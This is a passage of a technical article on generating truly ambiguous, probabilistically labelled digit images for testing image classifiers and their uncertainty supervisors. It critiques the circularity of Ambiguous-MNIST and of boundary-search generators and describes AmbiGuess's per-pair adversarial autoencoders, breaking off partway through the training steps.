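# Generating Labelled Ambiguous Images for Testing Image Classifiers Independently of the Model and Its Uncertainty Measures

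## What makes an image truly ambiguous

A truly ambiguous image belongs to more than one class, regardless of what any particular classifier outputs for it. A common example is a handwritten digit halfway between a 3 and an 8. Researchers generate such images in bulk, label each with a probability for every class, and test whether a classifier, or the monitor attached to it, detects them. They try to generate and label the images without using the network under test or its uncertainty measures, because otherwise the test would partly measure the network against itself.

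An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes in the pixels of an image and returns one number for each class. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describes the usual form, in which the numbers lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and each represents the probability of its class given the image. The last step in the network, a function called softmax, turns raw scores into numbers of this form but doesn't guarantee that they are right. A network that classifies digits returns ten numbers, which might be 0.9 for 3, 0.1 for 8 and close to 0 for the rest.

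A probabilistic label, like the network's output, gives a probability for each class, but it serves as the correct answer for scoring the network. Ordinary datasets name a single class per image, which amounts to a probability of 1 for that class and 0 for the others. MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits used in much of this research, is labelled this way. It has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (Wagstaff, 2025) reports that the best score on the test images has reached 99.87%, or 13 errors in 10,000.

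To say how spread out a set of class probabilities is, one computes its entropy,

$$H(p) = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$ and the logarithm is the natural one. Probabilities of 0.5 for 3 and 0.5 for 8 have an entropy of 0.69. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33, and if one class has everything the entropy is zero. Computed from the correct label, entropy measures how ambiguous the image is. Computed from a network's output it goes by the name of softmax entropy, and it measures only what that network returned. A good deal of confusion comes from taking softmax entropy for the entropy of the correct label.

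Softmax entropy is also one of the scores a supervisor can use. A supervisor is a monitor that scores each incoming image and raises an alarm when the classifier's answer looks unsafe to use. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car whose supervisor disengages the autopilot when uncertainty is high. Some supervisors use the network's outputs, and others measure how much the new image differs from the training images. To compare supervisors without choosing an alarm threshold, researchers use the AUC-ROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a supervisor scores a random problem image as more doubtful than a random nominal image (an ordinary one from the original dataset). Suppose two ambiguous digits score 0.9 and 0.4, and two nominal digits score 0.5 and 0.1. The ambiguous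 digit has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the input, and more training data cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data can reduce it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the aleatoric kind with handwriting, since many people write so badly that a 1 and a 7 look alike. A million more training digits would not help with those, because the same shapes would appear again, some labelled 1 and some labelled 7. A network trained without any 7s that have a bar through the stem has an epistemic problem, and adding a few hundred of them to the training data will probably fix it.

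Mutual information is a common attempt to measure the epistemic part. One trains several networks on the same data and averages their outputs. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) expresses the entropy of the averaged output as the sum of the mutual information and the average entropy of the separate outputs. For example, if two networks each return 0.5 for 3 and 0.5 for 8 on the same digit, the average and each separate output have an entropy of 0.69, so the mutual information is zero. If one network instead returns 1 for 3 and the other returns 1 for 8, the average is unchanged, but each separate output has an entropy of zero, so the mutual information is 0.69. Mutual information therefore distinguishes a digit that every network places between the two classes from one that the networks assign with certainty to different classes, while the averaged output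 is the same for both.

This two-way split is tidy, but people have read too much into it. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) point out that "aleatoric" has come to cover several quantities that can differ: the entropy of the process behind the training data, the entropy of the source of the evaluation answers (such as a human expert), and the average entropy of a model's own predictions. They also argue that mutual information only estimates how much uncertainty more data would remove, and that the estimate can be far off. *Position* (2025), a critical review of the split, considers a case much like the pair of opposed networks. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if measured by disagreement, but close to zero if measured by how many models remain possible, since only two are left.

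### A definition with no network in it

Weiss and colleagues avoid these difficulties by defining ambiguity without reference to a network. They write $P(c \mid x)$ for the probability that image $x$ belongs to class $c$ in the distribution underlying the ground truth (the correct answers). They call an image truly ambiguous if and only if $P(c \mid x) > 0$ for at least two classes.

Several other sorts of troublesome image fall outside the definition, and digits show why.

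| Kind of image | Example | Correct label | What causes the trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly ambiguous | A 3 whose left side almost closes into an 8 | Part 3, part 8 | The image itself |
| Out-of-distribution | A speckled but plain 7, for a network that trained on clean digits | 7 | Too few similar training images |
| Invalid | A picture of a shoe | No digit at all | There is no digit to recognise |
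| Mislabelled | A plain 4 that the dataset lists as a 9 | 4 | The entry in the dataset |
| Adversarial | A plain 3 with pixels altered so that one chosen network returns 8 | 3 | An attack on that network |
| At a decision boundary | A plain 4 for which one network returns 0.5 for 4 and 0.5 for 9 | 4 | What that network learned |

The kinds can overlap. Whether an image is out-of-distribution depends on the training set, so a truly ambiguous digit halfway between 3 and 8 may also be out-of-distribution for a network trained only on tidy digits. Damage to an image can also create ambiguity. Mucsányi and colleagues show a partly hidden two-digit number that could be 41 or 11, perhaps with even odds. Methods that test networks on corrupted images rely on the correct label surviving the corruption, but it does not survive when the corruption is severe enough.

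Weiss and colleagues' notation gives invalid images zero probability for every class, so the probabilities don't add up to 1. The cleanest fix is to add an eleventh answer, "not a digit". Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, allowed for this answer when they asked people to label digits.

Weiss and colleagues distinguish these kinds of input, all of which should raise an alarm, because each calls for a different response. Their example is a system that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. If an image shows an implant, which the training data hardly covered, the system can ask a doctor for the label and learn from it later. If an image holds too little information to tell whether there is cancer, the system should give a probability that patient and doctor can act on, and learning from the image would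 not help. If the input is not an ultrasound image at all, the system should refuse to answer.

Images at a decision boundary are the easiest to confuse with ambiguous ones. A decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a particular model switches from one class to another. In a well-trained network, it should run through the ambiguous images between the two classes. Weiss and colleagues explain that where it runs outside this ambiguous region, the network misclassifies the clear digits between the region and the boundary. An image on the boundary may therefore be ambiguous, clear or invalid, and generators that search for such images find the borderline cases of one network.

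Many papers nonetheless call an input ambiguous when it lies near a model's decision boundary. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026), which proposes a way to choose the test inputs most worth checking, computes an ambiguity score from how strongly rival classes compete with the predicted one among the network's internal features. A high score means the input is near the boundary. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (2024), on systems that may decline to answer, likewise holds that whether an input is ambiguous often depends on the trained model. This usage is sensible for deciding when a particular network should decline to answer, but success at finding such inputs is not evidence that a supervisor would notice a digit that could be either a 3 or an 8.

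### How much probability is enough

Read literally, the definition is far too broad. It counts a digit with a probability of 0.999 for 3 and 0.001 for 8 as truly ambiguous, although the entropy of its label is about 0.008 and hardly anyone would hesitate over it. Also, no measurement can distinguish a probability of zero from one slightly above zero. If the probabilities come from people's answers, one mistaken answer is enough to make an image count as ambiguous. Annotators disagreed on 39.63% of the MNIST digits that Pavlovic and colleagues showed them.

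In practice a threshold is needed, so Weiss and colleagues limit the gap between the two class probabilities. For test images the gap may be at most 0.25, so the most uneven label allowed is 0.625 to 0.375. For training images they allow a gap of 0.4, or 0.7 to 0.3, because they want those images to blend gradually into the nominal ones, whereas the test images should be clearly ambiguous. Neither limit follows from the definition. A digit labelled 0.9 to 0.1 is truly ambiguous by the definition but excluded from the test set, so a supervisor's score on that set covers only near-even cases.

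An image can also have so little of either digit that it stops being a digit. Weiss and colleagues generated one image meant to lie between 1 and 4. Someone who knows this can find both numbers in it, but neither stands out, and the researchers concede that some people may see no digit at all. A label of 0.5 and 0.5 cannot express this, because it is the same whether both readings are strong or both are weak.

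A "truly" ambiguous image is one that is ambiguous given its pixels and nothing else, since extra information can make the answer clearer. Wagstaff shows the same handwritten digit, which could be a 9 or a 5 on its own, at the end of two five-digit numbers. In one number, the other four digits come from random writers and don't help. In the other, all five digits come from one writer, and a clear 9 in the middle makes the last digit, which is labelled 5, look less like a 9. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, notes that aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible only for a fixed set of measurements, and that measuring something more can reduce it. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is no longer pure chance for anyone who knows the full physical state of the coin.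 MNIST itself lost some information when the original scans were shrunk from 128 by 128 pixels to 28 by 28.

### Three readings of the probability

This leaves open what $P(c \mid x)$ is a probability of. Pavlovic and colleagues raise the case of someone who means to write a 7 but makes the top stroke so short that most people would read a 1. What is the correct label?

One answer defines an image's ambiguity by how often people who put exactly this pattern on paper meant each digit. MNIST's labels are closest to this reading. Its digits come from forms on which, as Wagstaff recounts, each writer had to enter 130 digits, 13 of each kind, and Pavlovic and colleagues trace the labels to the writing process. On this reading, the short-topped 7 is a 7. But each label records only one occasion, and the same pixels practically never turn up again, so nobody can observe the frequency directly. Generated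 digits raise a more basic problem. Mukhoti and colleagues note that $P(c \mid x)$ has no meaning for an image that the process never produces, because the formula then divides by zero. If no person would ever write a certain blend of 3 and 8, there is no frequency with which its writers meant a 3.

Another answer is to use the distribution of people's judgements as the label. If eight in ten people say an image shows a 1 and two say a 7, the label is 0.8 for 1 and 0.2 for 7. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that where experts persistently disagree, the distribution of their annotations is the ground truth, and reducing it to one class destroys information. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) measures the disagreement as the entropy of the votes divided by the logarithm of the number of classes, so votes spread evenly over all classes score 1. An even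 split between two of ten digits scores only 0.30. Mucsányi and colleagues are slightly more cautious, treating the 47 to 63 votes per image in CIFAR-10H, a set of small colour photographs, as an approximation to the true distribution "according to human knowledge".

Anyone can collect votes again to check a result, but people also disagree because they are careless or do not know the conventions, and the form of the question affects the result. Pavlovic and colleagues asked people to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. A person who said yes to both 1 and 7 contributed half a vote to each. If asked for a single choice, the same person would have given a full vote to one digit.

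The remaining answer takes the label from a generative model, a network that has learned to produce images of each class. Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, train one such model per class, of a type called a normalizing flow, whose steps are reversible and therefore let one calculate how probable any given image is under that class. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(c \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid c)\,\pi_c}{\sum_{c'} p(x \mid c')\,\pi_{c'}}$$

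where $p(x \mid c)$ is the density that the model for class $c$ assigns to the image and $\pi_c$ is how common the class is. No annotator is involved and the result is exact, but exact only for the synthetic world that the models define. Khorasani and colleagues say so themselves, and add that conclusions carry over only as far as that world resembles the real data.

The share $\pi_c$ can change the label considerably. If the models for 3 and 8 assign an image the same density and the two classes are equally common, the label is 0.5 for each class. If 3s are twice as common as 8s, the same image is labelled 0.67 for 3 and 0.33 for 8, and the gap is too wide for the test set of Weiss and colleagues. Such imbalances occur in real data, since Wagstaff found 3 among the most common digits in American ZIP codes and 8 among the rarest.

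The threshold problem also arises with flows. They start from a Gaussian density, which is nowhere zero, so in principle every image has some probability under every class and is therefore truly ambiguous. Khorasani and colleagues computed an average label entropy of 0.012 for their animal faces (cats, dogs and wild animals), so the typical face is barely ambiguous even though it meets the definition.

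The three answers can disagree. Most people who write the short-topped 7 might intend a 7, while a majority vote might label it a 1, and a generative model might be nearly certain it is a 1 because the sevens in its training data were mostly tidy. In an actual example from AmbiGuess, the dataset Weiss and colleagues produced with their generator of the same name, one digit looks like an ordinary 0 to most people. The network that computes the labels also gave 1 a high probability because of a faint slanted line inside the 0.

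Weiss and colleagues do not explicitly choose between the readings. Their formula refers to the distribution behind the ground truth, which suggests the process that produced the image, but they explain it through a hypothetical, perfectly trained expert and say that true ambiguity and human ambiguity are equivalent in simple domains. An expert with complete knowledge of how people write would indeed report how often writers meant each digit, but ordinary annotators report their impressions. The majority of annotators disagreed with the original label on about 3% of the MNIST digits in the study by Pavlovic and colleagues. Human judgement still seems the safest standard to use when the three conflict, because generated digits have no writer and it is the only standard that an outsider can check for them without trusting a model.

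### Eighteen digits in three hundred

Ambiguous digits can also be picked out from existing handwritten ones instead of generated, but Weiss and colleagues found few in the MNIST test set. They ran an off-the-shelf classifier over the 10,000 images and inspected by eye the 300 with the highest softmax entropy. They judged 18 to be possibly ambiguous, and only a few of those clearly so. Some of the other 282 were invalid. In others the digit was clear, but the classifier had not put most of its probability on one class.

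MNIST may contain more than these eighteen ambiguous digits. The choice was subjective, as Weiss and colleagues say, and a digit that deserved a split label but got 0.99 from this classifier would not have been among the 300. Mukhoti and colleagues give another reason to distrust this selection method. Softmax entropy tends to be high for ambiguous in-distribution digits, but for out-of-distribution images it can take any value and varies from one network to the next, so a different classifier might well have selected a different 300.

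Even a generous correction would leave too few images to compare supervisors reliably. With 18 problem images, each accounts for more than five percentage points of the AUC-ROC, so two or three lucky scores could reverse the order of two supervisors. The 18 images also lack probabilistic labels. Each has a single digit as its MNIST label, and the alternatives are digits that three researchers thought possible when they looked at the images.

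## Why test images should not depend on the model or its uncertainty measures

Weiss and colleagues used softmax entropy to find the eighteen ambiguous MNIST digits. Testing supervisors on those digits would favor any supervisor that uses softmax entropy, because the researchers only looked at digits that scored high on that measure.

Weiss and colleagues call this problem circularity, and they made avoiding it a design goal of their generator, AmbiGuess.

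1. Every uncertainty measure makes mistakes. It gives some ambiguous images low scores and some clear images high ones.
2. If researchers keep only images with high scores on a measure, they keep the ambiguous images that it detects and lose the ones it misses.
3. Closely related measures tend to miss the same images, so they benefit too.
4. A measure of another kind misses different images, and many of those stay in the test.

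The test therefore favours the measure behind the selection, and its relatives, over everything else.

Some uncertainty measures are closely related. Four of the supervisors that Weiss and colleagues tested use a single softmax output: the highest probability, the gap between the two highest, the entropy, and DeepGini, which is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities. Suppose a network returns $p$ for one digit, $1-p$ for another and nothing for the rest, with $p$ at least 0.5. The highest probability is then $p$, the gap is $2p-1$ and DeepGini is $2p(1-p)$. All four scores depend only on $p$ and rank such images in the same order of uncertainty, so selecting images by any one score gives the same result as selecting by the others.

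Labels can cause the same problem. Suppose a classifier supplies the labels, and it assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of the classes 0 and 1 for a digit that everyone reads as a 0. A network that makes the same mistake will look perfectly calibrated on this digit, while a network that assigns 0.99 to class 0 will look overconfident.

Selecting test images by an uncertainty measure excludes any ambiguous images that the measure scores low, so the test can't reveal those mistakes. A ranking of supervisors based on such a test could still be right, since the selection would do no harm if the measure gave every ambiguous image a high score. But the test can't be used to check whether it does.

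### Ten images and two measures

An invented example shows how much selection can matter. Two uncertainty measures, A and B, give these scores to six ambiguous digits and four nominal ones.

| Digit | Kind | Measure A | Measure B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ambiguous | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Ambiguous | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | Ambiguous | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 4 | Ambiguous | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 5 | Ambiguous | 0.15 | 0.70 |
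| 6 | Ambiguous | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 7 | Nominal | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 8 | Nominal | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 9 | Nominal | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 10 | Nominal | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Pairing every ambiguous digit with every nominal one gives 24 pairs. Measure A scores the ambiguous digit higher in 15 of them and measure B does so in 21, so B is the better supervisor, with an AUC-ROC of 0.88 compared with 0.63 for A.

Suppose the test makers had kept only the ambiguous digits that score above 0.5 on A, which are digits 1, 2 and 3. A now orders all 12 pairs correctly and has an AUC-ROC of 1.00, while B orders 9 correctly and drops to 0.75. The ranking of the two measures has reversed, although no score has changed. The reversal comes from selecting digits by their scores on A rather than from having fewer digits, because three ambiguous digits picked at random would on average leave both AUC-ROCs unchanged.

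Discarding images with high scores has the opposite effect. If the makers had thrown out every ambiguous digit that scores above 0.55 on B, only digits 1 and 3 would be left. A would again reach 1.00, and B would fall to 0.63.

The example is extreme because A misses half of the ambiguous digits. The shift would be smaller with two good measures, but good supervisors also have similar scores. Most of the best ones in the study by Weiss and colleagues score 0.96 or 0.97 on ambiguous digits, so even a slight bias could change which one ranks highest.

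### How Mukhoti and colleagues built Ambiguous-MNIST

The Ambiguous-MNIST dataset prompted the charge of circularity. Mukhoti and colleagues made it to show that high entropy can come from either ambiguous digits or unfamiliar images, which is hard to see on a dataset as clean as MNIST.

Mukhoti and colleagues began with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network whose encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, its code, and whose decoder turns a code back into an image. The space of possible codes is called the latent space. They mixed the codes of two different MNIST digits and decoded the result. Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024), in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*, compare this method with mixing pixels and find that mixed pixels combine unnaturally, while decoded mixtures still look fairly realistic. This step uses no classifier, but the VAE learned from MNIST, so its digits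 reflect the handwriting in MNIST and any gaps in it.

To label the mixtures, Mukhoti and colleagues ran them through an ensemble of ready-made MNIST classifiers and drew several labels for each image from the ensemble's softmax probabilities. If the ensemble returns 0.6 for 3 and 0.4 for 8, each draw has a 60% chance of giving a 3. The labels treated as correct therefore depend on classifiers of the kind that the dataset is supposed to test.

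The released dataset has ten labels per image, according to its PyPI download page, *DDU's Dirty-MNIST*. Ten draws only roughly approximate the ensemble's probabilities. If the ensemble gives an image a probability of 0.9 for 3 and 0.1 for 8, there is a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) that all ten labels are 3, which makes the image's label look unambiguous. This may partly explain why Weiss and colleagues found that 37% of the images in Ambiguous-MNIST have unambiguous labels.

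Next, Mukhoti and colleagues used the ensemble's mutual information to remove "junk" images. This makes sense because networks trained on the same digits often disagree about an image that resembles none of them. But they can also disagree about a good ambiguous digit, with one network favouring 3 and another favouring 8. The filter removes those digits too, so mutual information will tend to be low on the ambiguous digits that remain.

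Finally, they grouped the images by class and chose images from each class across the range of softmax entropy to include both slightly and very ambiguous digits. Softmax entropy therefore also affected which images went into the dataset.

Dirty-MNIST combines MNIST with Ambiguous-MNIST and has 120,000 training images, but far fewer of them are distinct. According to PyPI, the ambiguous half contains 6,000 images, each repeated ten times with a different draw of the label. The package adds a little random noise to every copy so that methods for choosing training data cannot skip the duplicates. When Pavlovic and colleagues loaded the ambiguous images without noise, they found 1,392 further duplicates and only 10,608 distinct images in all. They also report that some test images overlap with the training images, so researchers may be testing a network on digits for which it has already learned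 the ensemble's labels.

One of Mukhoti and colleagues' own experiments shows how the construction could affect a comparison. They let several methods pick training images from a pool of 1,000 MNIST digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. A good method should mostly avoid the ambiguous digits, because the network learns little from them. Picking by softmax entropy gave a peak accuracy of only about 50%, and picking by mutual information did much better. But the filter had already removed the ambiguous digits with the highest mutual information, the ones that method was most likely to pick by mistake. The effect may be small here, since the networks in this experiment started with only 20 training digits and need not disagree about the same images as the fully trained ensemble. Still, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from using mutual information and how much from the filter.

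### What the makers' defence answers

In defence of their ambiguous digits, Mukhoti and colleagues discarded all the networks in the ensemble, trained new ones and found that the digits produced high softmax entropy whichever architecture they used. This rules out the possibility that the digits produce high entropy in only one set of networks. Networks that start from different random weights make different accidental mistakes, so an image that produced high entropy only because of such a mistake would probably not do so in the new networks.

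The new networks were not fully independent of the old ensemble, however, because they were trained on Dirty-MNIST, which includes ambiguous digits with labels drawn from that ensemble. If the same image appears six times with the label 3 and four times with the label 8, a network minimizes its training error by predicting probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. High entropy on similar test digits therefore partly reflects the ensemble's labels.

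Weiss and colleagues trained networks on ordinary MNIST alone, and the networks' average entropy was 0.68 on Ambiguous-MNIST and 0.11 on nominal digits. Many of the ambiguous images are evidently hard to classify even for a network that has never seen the ensemble's labels, so the high uncertainty isn't only a product of those labels.

But testing new networks doesn't restore the ambiguous digits that the filter removed. Finding high softmax entropy on images chosen partly by softmax entropy shows little about how the measure would do on other ambiguous digits, or how a different kind of measure would compare. It also doesn't show that the labels are right. When Pavlovic and colleagues scored networks trained on the ensemble's labels against people's majority answers instead of those labels, accuracy fell by 23 to 32 percentage points on digits that people disagreed about.

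Weiss and colleagues accept that the dataset was valuable for the original paper's purposes, but they object to using it as a standard benchmark for supervisors.

### Dirty-MNIST as a standard test

Dirty-MNIST has nevertheless become a standard benchmark, at least in research on Bayesian neural networks, which learn a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (Borras, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "primary community standard" for evaluating both kinds of uncertainty in such networks. *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass* (2025) uses it for the same purpose. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) uses it to check whether a different method of estimating uncertainty still works on noisy data.

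Researchers usually train on MNIST and Ambiguous-MNIST and keep Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing, for testing only. Borras and colleagues measure aleatoric uncertainty by how well softmax entropy separates Ambiguous-MNIST from MNIST, and epistemic uncertainty by how well mutual information separates Fashion-MNIST from both digit sets. They also plot the two measures against each other, and in the ideal plot ambiguous digits have high softmax entropy and almost no mutual information.

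This ideal closely matches how Mukhoti and colleagues chose the digits. They discarded those with high mutual information and used softmax entropy to pick from the rest. A network that produces the expected plot may separate the two kinds of uncertainty, but the choice of digits makes that plot easier to produce, because digits that would have landed in the wrong part of it were the most likely to be discarded.

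Borras and colleagues mainly want to know whether a Bayesian network still works when they store each of its numbers in only 4 bits. They compare versions of the same network using the same measures, so any advantage from the choice of digits should be roughly equal for all versions. The choice would matter much more if they were comparing mutual information with an unrelated measure, or making a claim about how well mutual information ignores ambiguity in general.

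### Images from a network's decision boundary

Several other generators depend on the tested network itself, because they look for images near its decision boundary. SINVAD, by Kang and colleagues, uses a VAE to turn a digit from the MNIST test set into a code. A genetic algorithm then repeatedly makes random changes to the code and combines the most successful versions. Versions fail if the network still predicts the original class, and among the rest, those closer to the original code score better. The search therefore tends towards the smallest change that changes the predicted class. DeepJanus, by Riccio and Tonella, also searches for the boundary, but it models digits with Bézier curves (smooth curves defined by a few control points) instead of a VAE.

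Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *BAYES-TREX*, choose the network's output in advance and then sample realistic images that produce it. If $f(x)$ is the output for image $x$ and $q$ is the desired output, such as 0.5 for 1 and 0.5 for 7, they sample from

$$p(x \mid f(x)=q) \propto p(x)\,p(f(x)=q \mid x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is high for images that resemble the data, and the other factor favours images with the desired output. Since almost no image matches the target exactly, Booth and colleagues also accept outputs close to it. The images sampled for 1 and 7 had an average output of 0.49 for each class.

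These images are thus called ambiguous only because of the network's output. Booth and colleagues say that they are ambiguous from the classifier's perspective and that people may easily recognise some of them. The results also depend on the network. An overconfident network may yield few or no images with evenly split outputs, even if the data contain many ambiguous digits.

Such images would make a particularly bad test of softmax entropy. An output of 0.5 and 0.5 has an entropy of 0.69, well above that of most nominal digits. The AUC-ROC would be close to 1 even if people could easily read every image.

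GASTeN (generative adversarial stress test networks) uses the tested network even earlier, by including its predictions in the training objective of the image generator. In *Finding Patterns in Ambiguity*, Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues applied it to small classifiers that separate two classes, such as 7 and 1. They generated 15,000 images per task and discarded those that were not close to the classifier's boundary, which removed 86% on average. The remaining images were much less realistic. Their Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far a set of generated images is from real ones, rose by 250 points on average. For comparison, the VAE that Booth and colleagues trained on MNIST scored 72. Some increase is expected because ambiguous digits are rare in MNIST, but Gomes and colleagues also note that many images at the boundary are noise with no pattern that people can see.

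Boundary searches can still find true ambiguity. Gomes and colleagues noticed that all the representative images they examined from the boundary between 7 and 1 lacked part of the top of the 7. Such images resemble the short-topped 7 that most people might read as a 1.

Kang and colleagues measured how confusing people found images made by SINVAD and by two adversarial attacks, using each method to alter the same 100 digits. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much each image resembled each of the two classes on either side of the boundary. The confusion score was 5 minus the difference between the two ratings. SINVAD's images were more confusing than those of the fast gradient sign method, the more confusing of the two attacks, with an effect size (Cliff's delta) of 0.26 on MNIST. If there are no ties, this means that a random SINVAD image scores higher than a random image from that attack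 about 63% of the time.

That comparison is easy to win, because adversarial attacks normally leave the digit looking the same. The confusion score is also a flawed measure of ambiguity, because an image that looks like neither digit gets a rating of 1 for both and therefore the maximum score of 5. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the score doesn't directly measure whether an image is valid. Their study supports the view that searching among realistic images makes true ambiguity more likely, but someone still has to check each image without relying on the network.

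### Independent of what?

Test images can depend on the tested network, on networks with a similar architecture, on the training data or on the uncertainty measures. Each of these can affect the choice of images, their labels, or both. In the table, "images" means that only the choice of images depends on the item at the top of the column, and "both" means that the labels do too.

| Method | Tested network | Similar architectures | Training data | Uncertainty measures |
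|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINVAD, DeepJanus, Bayes-TrEx, GASTeN | Images | Images | Images | Images |
| Eighteen digits from the MNIST test set | Neither | Possibly images | Images | Images |
| Ambiguous-MNIST | Neither | Possibly both | Both | Both |
| Ambiguous-MNIST digits with labels from people | Neither | Images | Images | Images |
| AmbiGuess | Neither | Neither | Both | Neither |

The boundary searches have no entry for labels because they don't produce probabilistic ones. Using the network's output as the label would change every "images" in that row to "both". The Ambiguous-MNIST labels count as dependent on uncertainty measures because they come from softmax probabilities, the kind of numbers used to compute softmax entropy.

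The choice of images can still depend on a model when people provide the labels. Pavlovic and colleagues used a simple network to select the digits for their annotators. They trained it for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on Ambiguous-MNIST and recorded the probability it gave to each digit's label after each epoch. They classed digits as easy if the average probability was above 0.7 and varied little, hard if it was below 0.3 and varied little, and ambiguous if it was in between and varied more. The network had one hidden layer, as did one of the three networks they later tested. The annotators' answers then replaced the ensemble's labels, but the annotators never saw digits outside the three groups.

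Test images are hardest to make independent of the training data. If MNIST contained no sevens with a bar through the stem, a generator trained on it would be unlikely to draw them. A classifier trained on it might fail badly on ambiguous digits with such a bar, but the test would probably miss the problem because it would contain no such digits. Using a different architecture for the generator does not help.

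AmbiGuess has this weakness too. It uses no classifier or supervisor and takes its labels from a part of the generator, but the generator learns from the same MNIST training images as the networks under test. AmbiGuess keeps an image only if the gap between its two class probabilities is small enough, and it measures that gap with the same formula as one of the supervisors that Weiss and colleagues compared. AmbiGuess applies the formula to the generator's probabilities, while the supervisor applies it to the classifier's. This makes the test more independent as long as the generator and classifier make different mistakes, but some of the circularity returns if both have learned the same mistakes from the shared data.

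Making the test images from entirely separate data would also have a drawback. Digits in an unfamiliar style are out-of-distribution, so a supervisor might flag them for their style and appear to detect ambiguity. To avoid this, Mukhoti et al. and Weiss et al. add generated ambiguous digits to the training data of the networks they test. This makes the test digits familiar, but it also makes the network depend on the generator, because the network learns the generator's style and labels before the test. Weiss et al. always paired training and test digits from the same generator, even when they compared AmbiGuess with Ambiguous-MNIST. Training on digits from one generator and testing on digits from the other would reduce this dependence, but the test digits would be less familiar.

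## How AmbiGuess builds images between two classes

Mukhoti and colleagues decoded a large number of mixed digits and then needed classifiers to find the ambiguous ones. AmbiGuess avoids that search by arranging the latent space during training so that ambiguous images should lie in a known region, then taking images only from that region.

Weiss and colleagues set four goals for the design:

1. Every image should be truly ambiguous and have a probabilistic label. Anyone who needs a single class, or a list of plausible classes, can derive it from the probabilities.
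2. The generator should not depend on any particular network under test, so that one dataset can serve for all of them.
3. The generator should not use an uncertainty measure, to avoid circularity.
4. The generator should be able to produce many different images.

The goal of probabilistic labels makes independence harder to achieve, because some network has to compute the probabilities.

### Why a path from 0 to 7 can run through the 4s

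AmbiGuess uses autoencoders, which have an encoder and a decoder like the VAE behind Ambiguous-MNIST. Training reduces the reconstruction loss, which is the difference between the original image and the one rebuilt from its code. For the released datasets, Weiss and colleagues compressed each 784-pixel image into two numbers, so every image becomes a point on a plane. Digits of the same class tend to cluster there, because similar images can share similar codes without adding much reconstruction loss.

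After training, the decoder can turn any point on the plane into an image, even if no training image has that code. One way to blend two digits is to draw a straight line between their clusters and decode the points along it. For this to work, the clusters should be far enough apart to leave room for gradual blends, and no other cluster should be near the line.

Ordinary autoencoders usually fail on both counts. Weiss and colleagues show the latent space of a variational autoencoder trained on all ten digits, where the line from the 0s to the 7s crosses the 4s. A point in that stretch decodes to a 4, perhaps an unambiguous one. A generator that labelled images by their position along the line might label this one half 0 and half 7.

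Ten clusters have little room in a two-dimensional latent space. More dimensions give them more room, but ordinary training does not keep other clusters off the path between two clusters. This is one reason mixing codes was not enough for Ambiguous-MNIST. The two mixed digits do not determine which digits the result resembles, so Mukhoti and colleagues had to use an ensemble to determine this.

### One autoencoder for each pair of classes

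Weiss and colleagues solve the problem of third classes by training a separate autoencoder for each pair of classes. The one for 0 and 7 is trained without any 4s, so there is no cluster of 4s for the path to cross. Ten classes require 45 autoencoders, and datasets with more classes require many more. But two classes vary less than ten, so Weiss and colleagues expect each autoencoder to need fewer parameters and less training.

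A blend may resemble a class that was left out of the training data. For example, a 0 with part of the stem of a 7 might look like a 9. The autoencoder for 0 and 7 wasn't trained on 9s, and the label it produces always gives the other eight digits a probability of zero.

### Three training steps

Even with two classes, ordinary training doesn't control where the clusters form, and they may touch. Weiss and colleagues control their position with a regularized adversarial autoencoder. Makhzani, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the design in *Adversarial Autoencoders* (2015). They choose a distribution for the codes in advance, then train the encoder to produce it.

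For two classes $c_1$ and $c_2$, Weiss and colleagues give the example

$$p(z \mid c_1) = \mathcal{N}\big((-3,0),(1,1)\big), \qquad p(z \mid c_2) = \mathcal{N}\big((3,0),(1,1)\big)$$

where $z$ is a code. The codes of one class should form a round Gaussian cloud centred on $(-3,0)$ and those of the other class a similar cloud centred on $(3,0)$, both with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction.

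A third network, the discriminator, helps to bring this about. It receives a code together with a class and returns a score for whether the code is a random draw from that class's Gaussian or the encoder's code for a real image. Each epoch of training has three steps:

1. The encoder and decoder learn to reduce the reconstruction loss.
2. The discriminator learns to distinguish codes drawn from the Gaussians from codes produced by the encoder.
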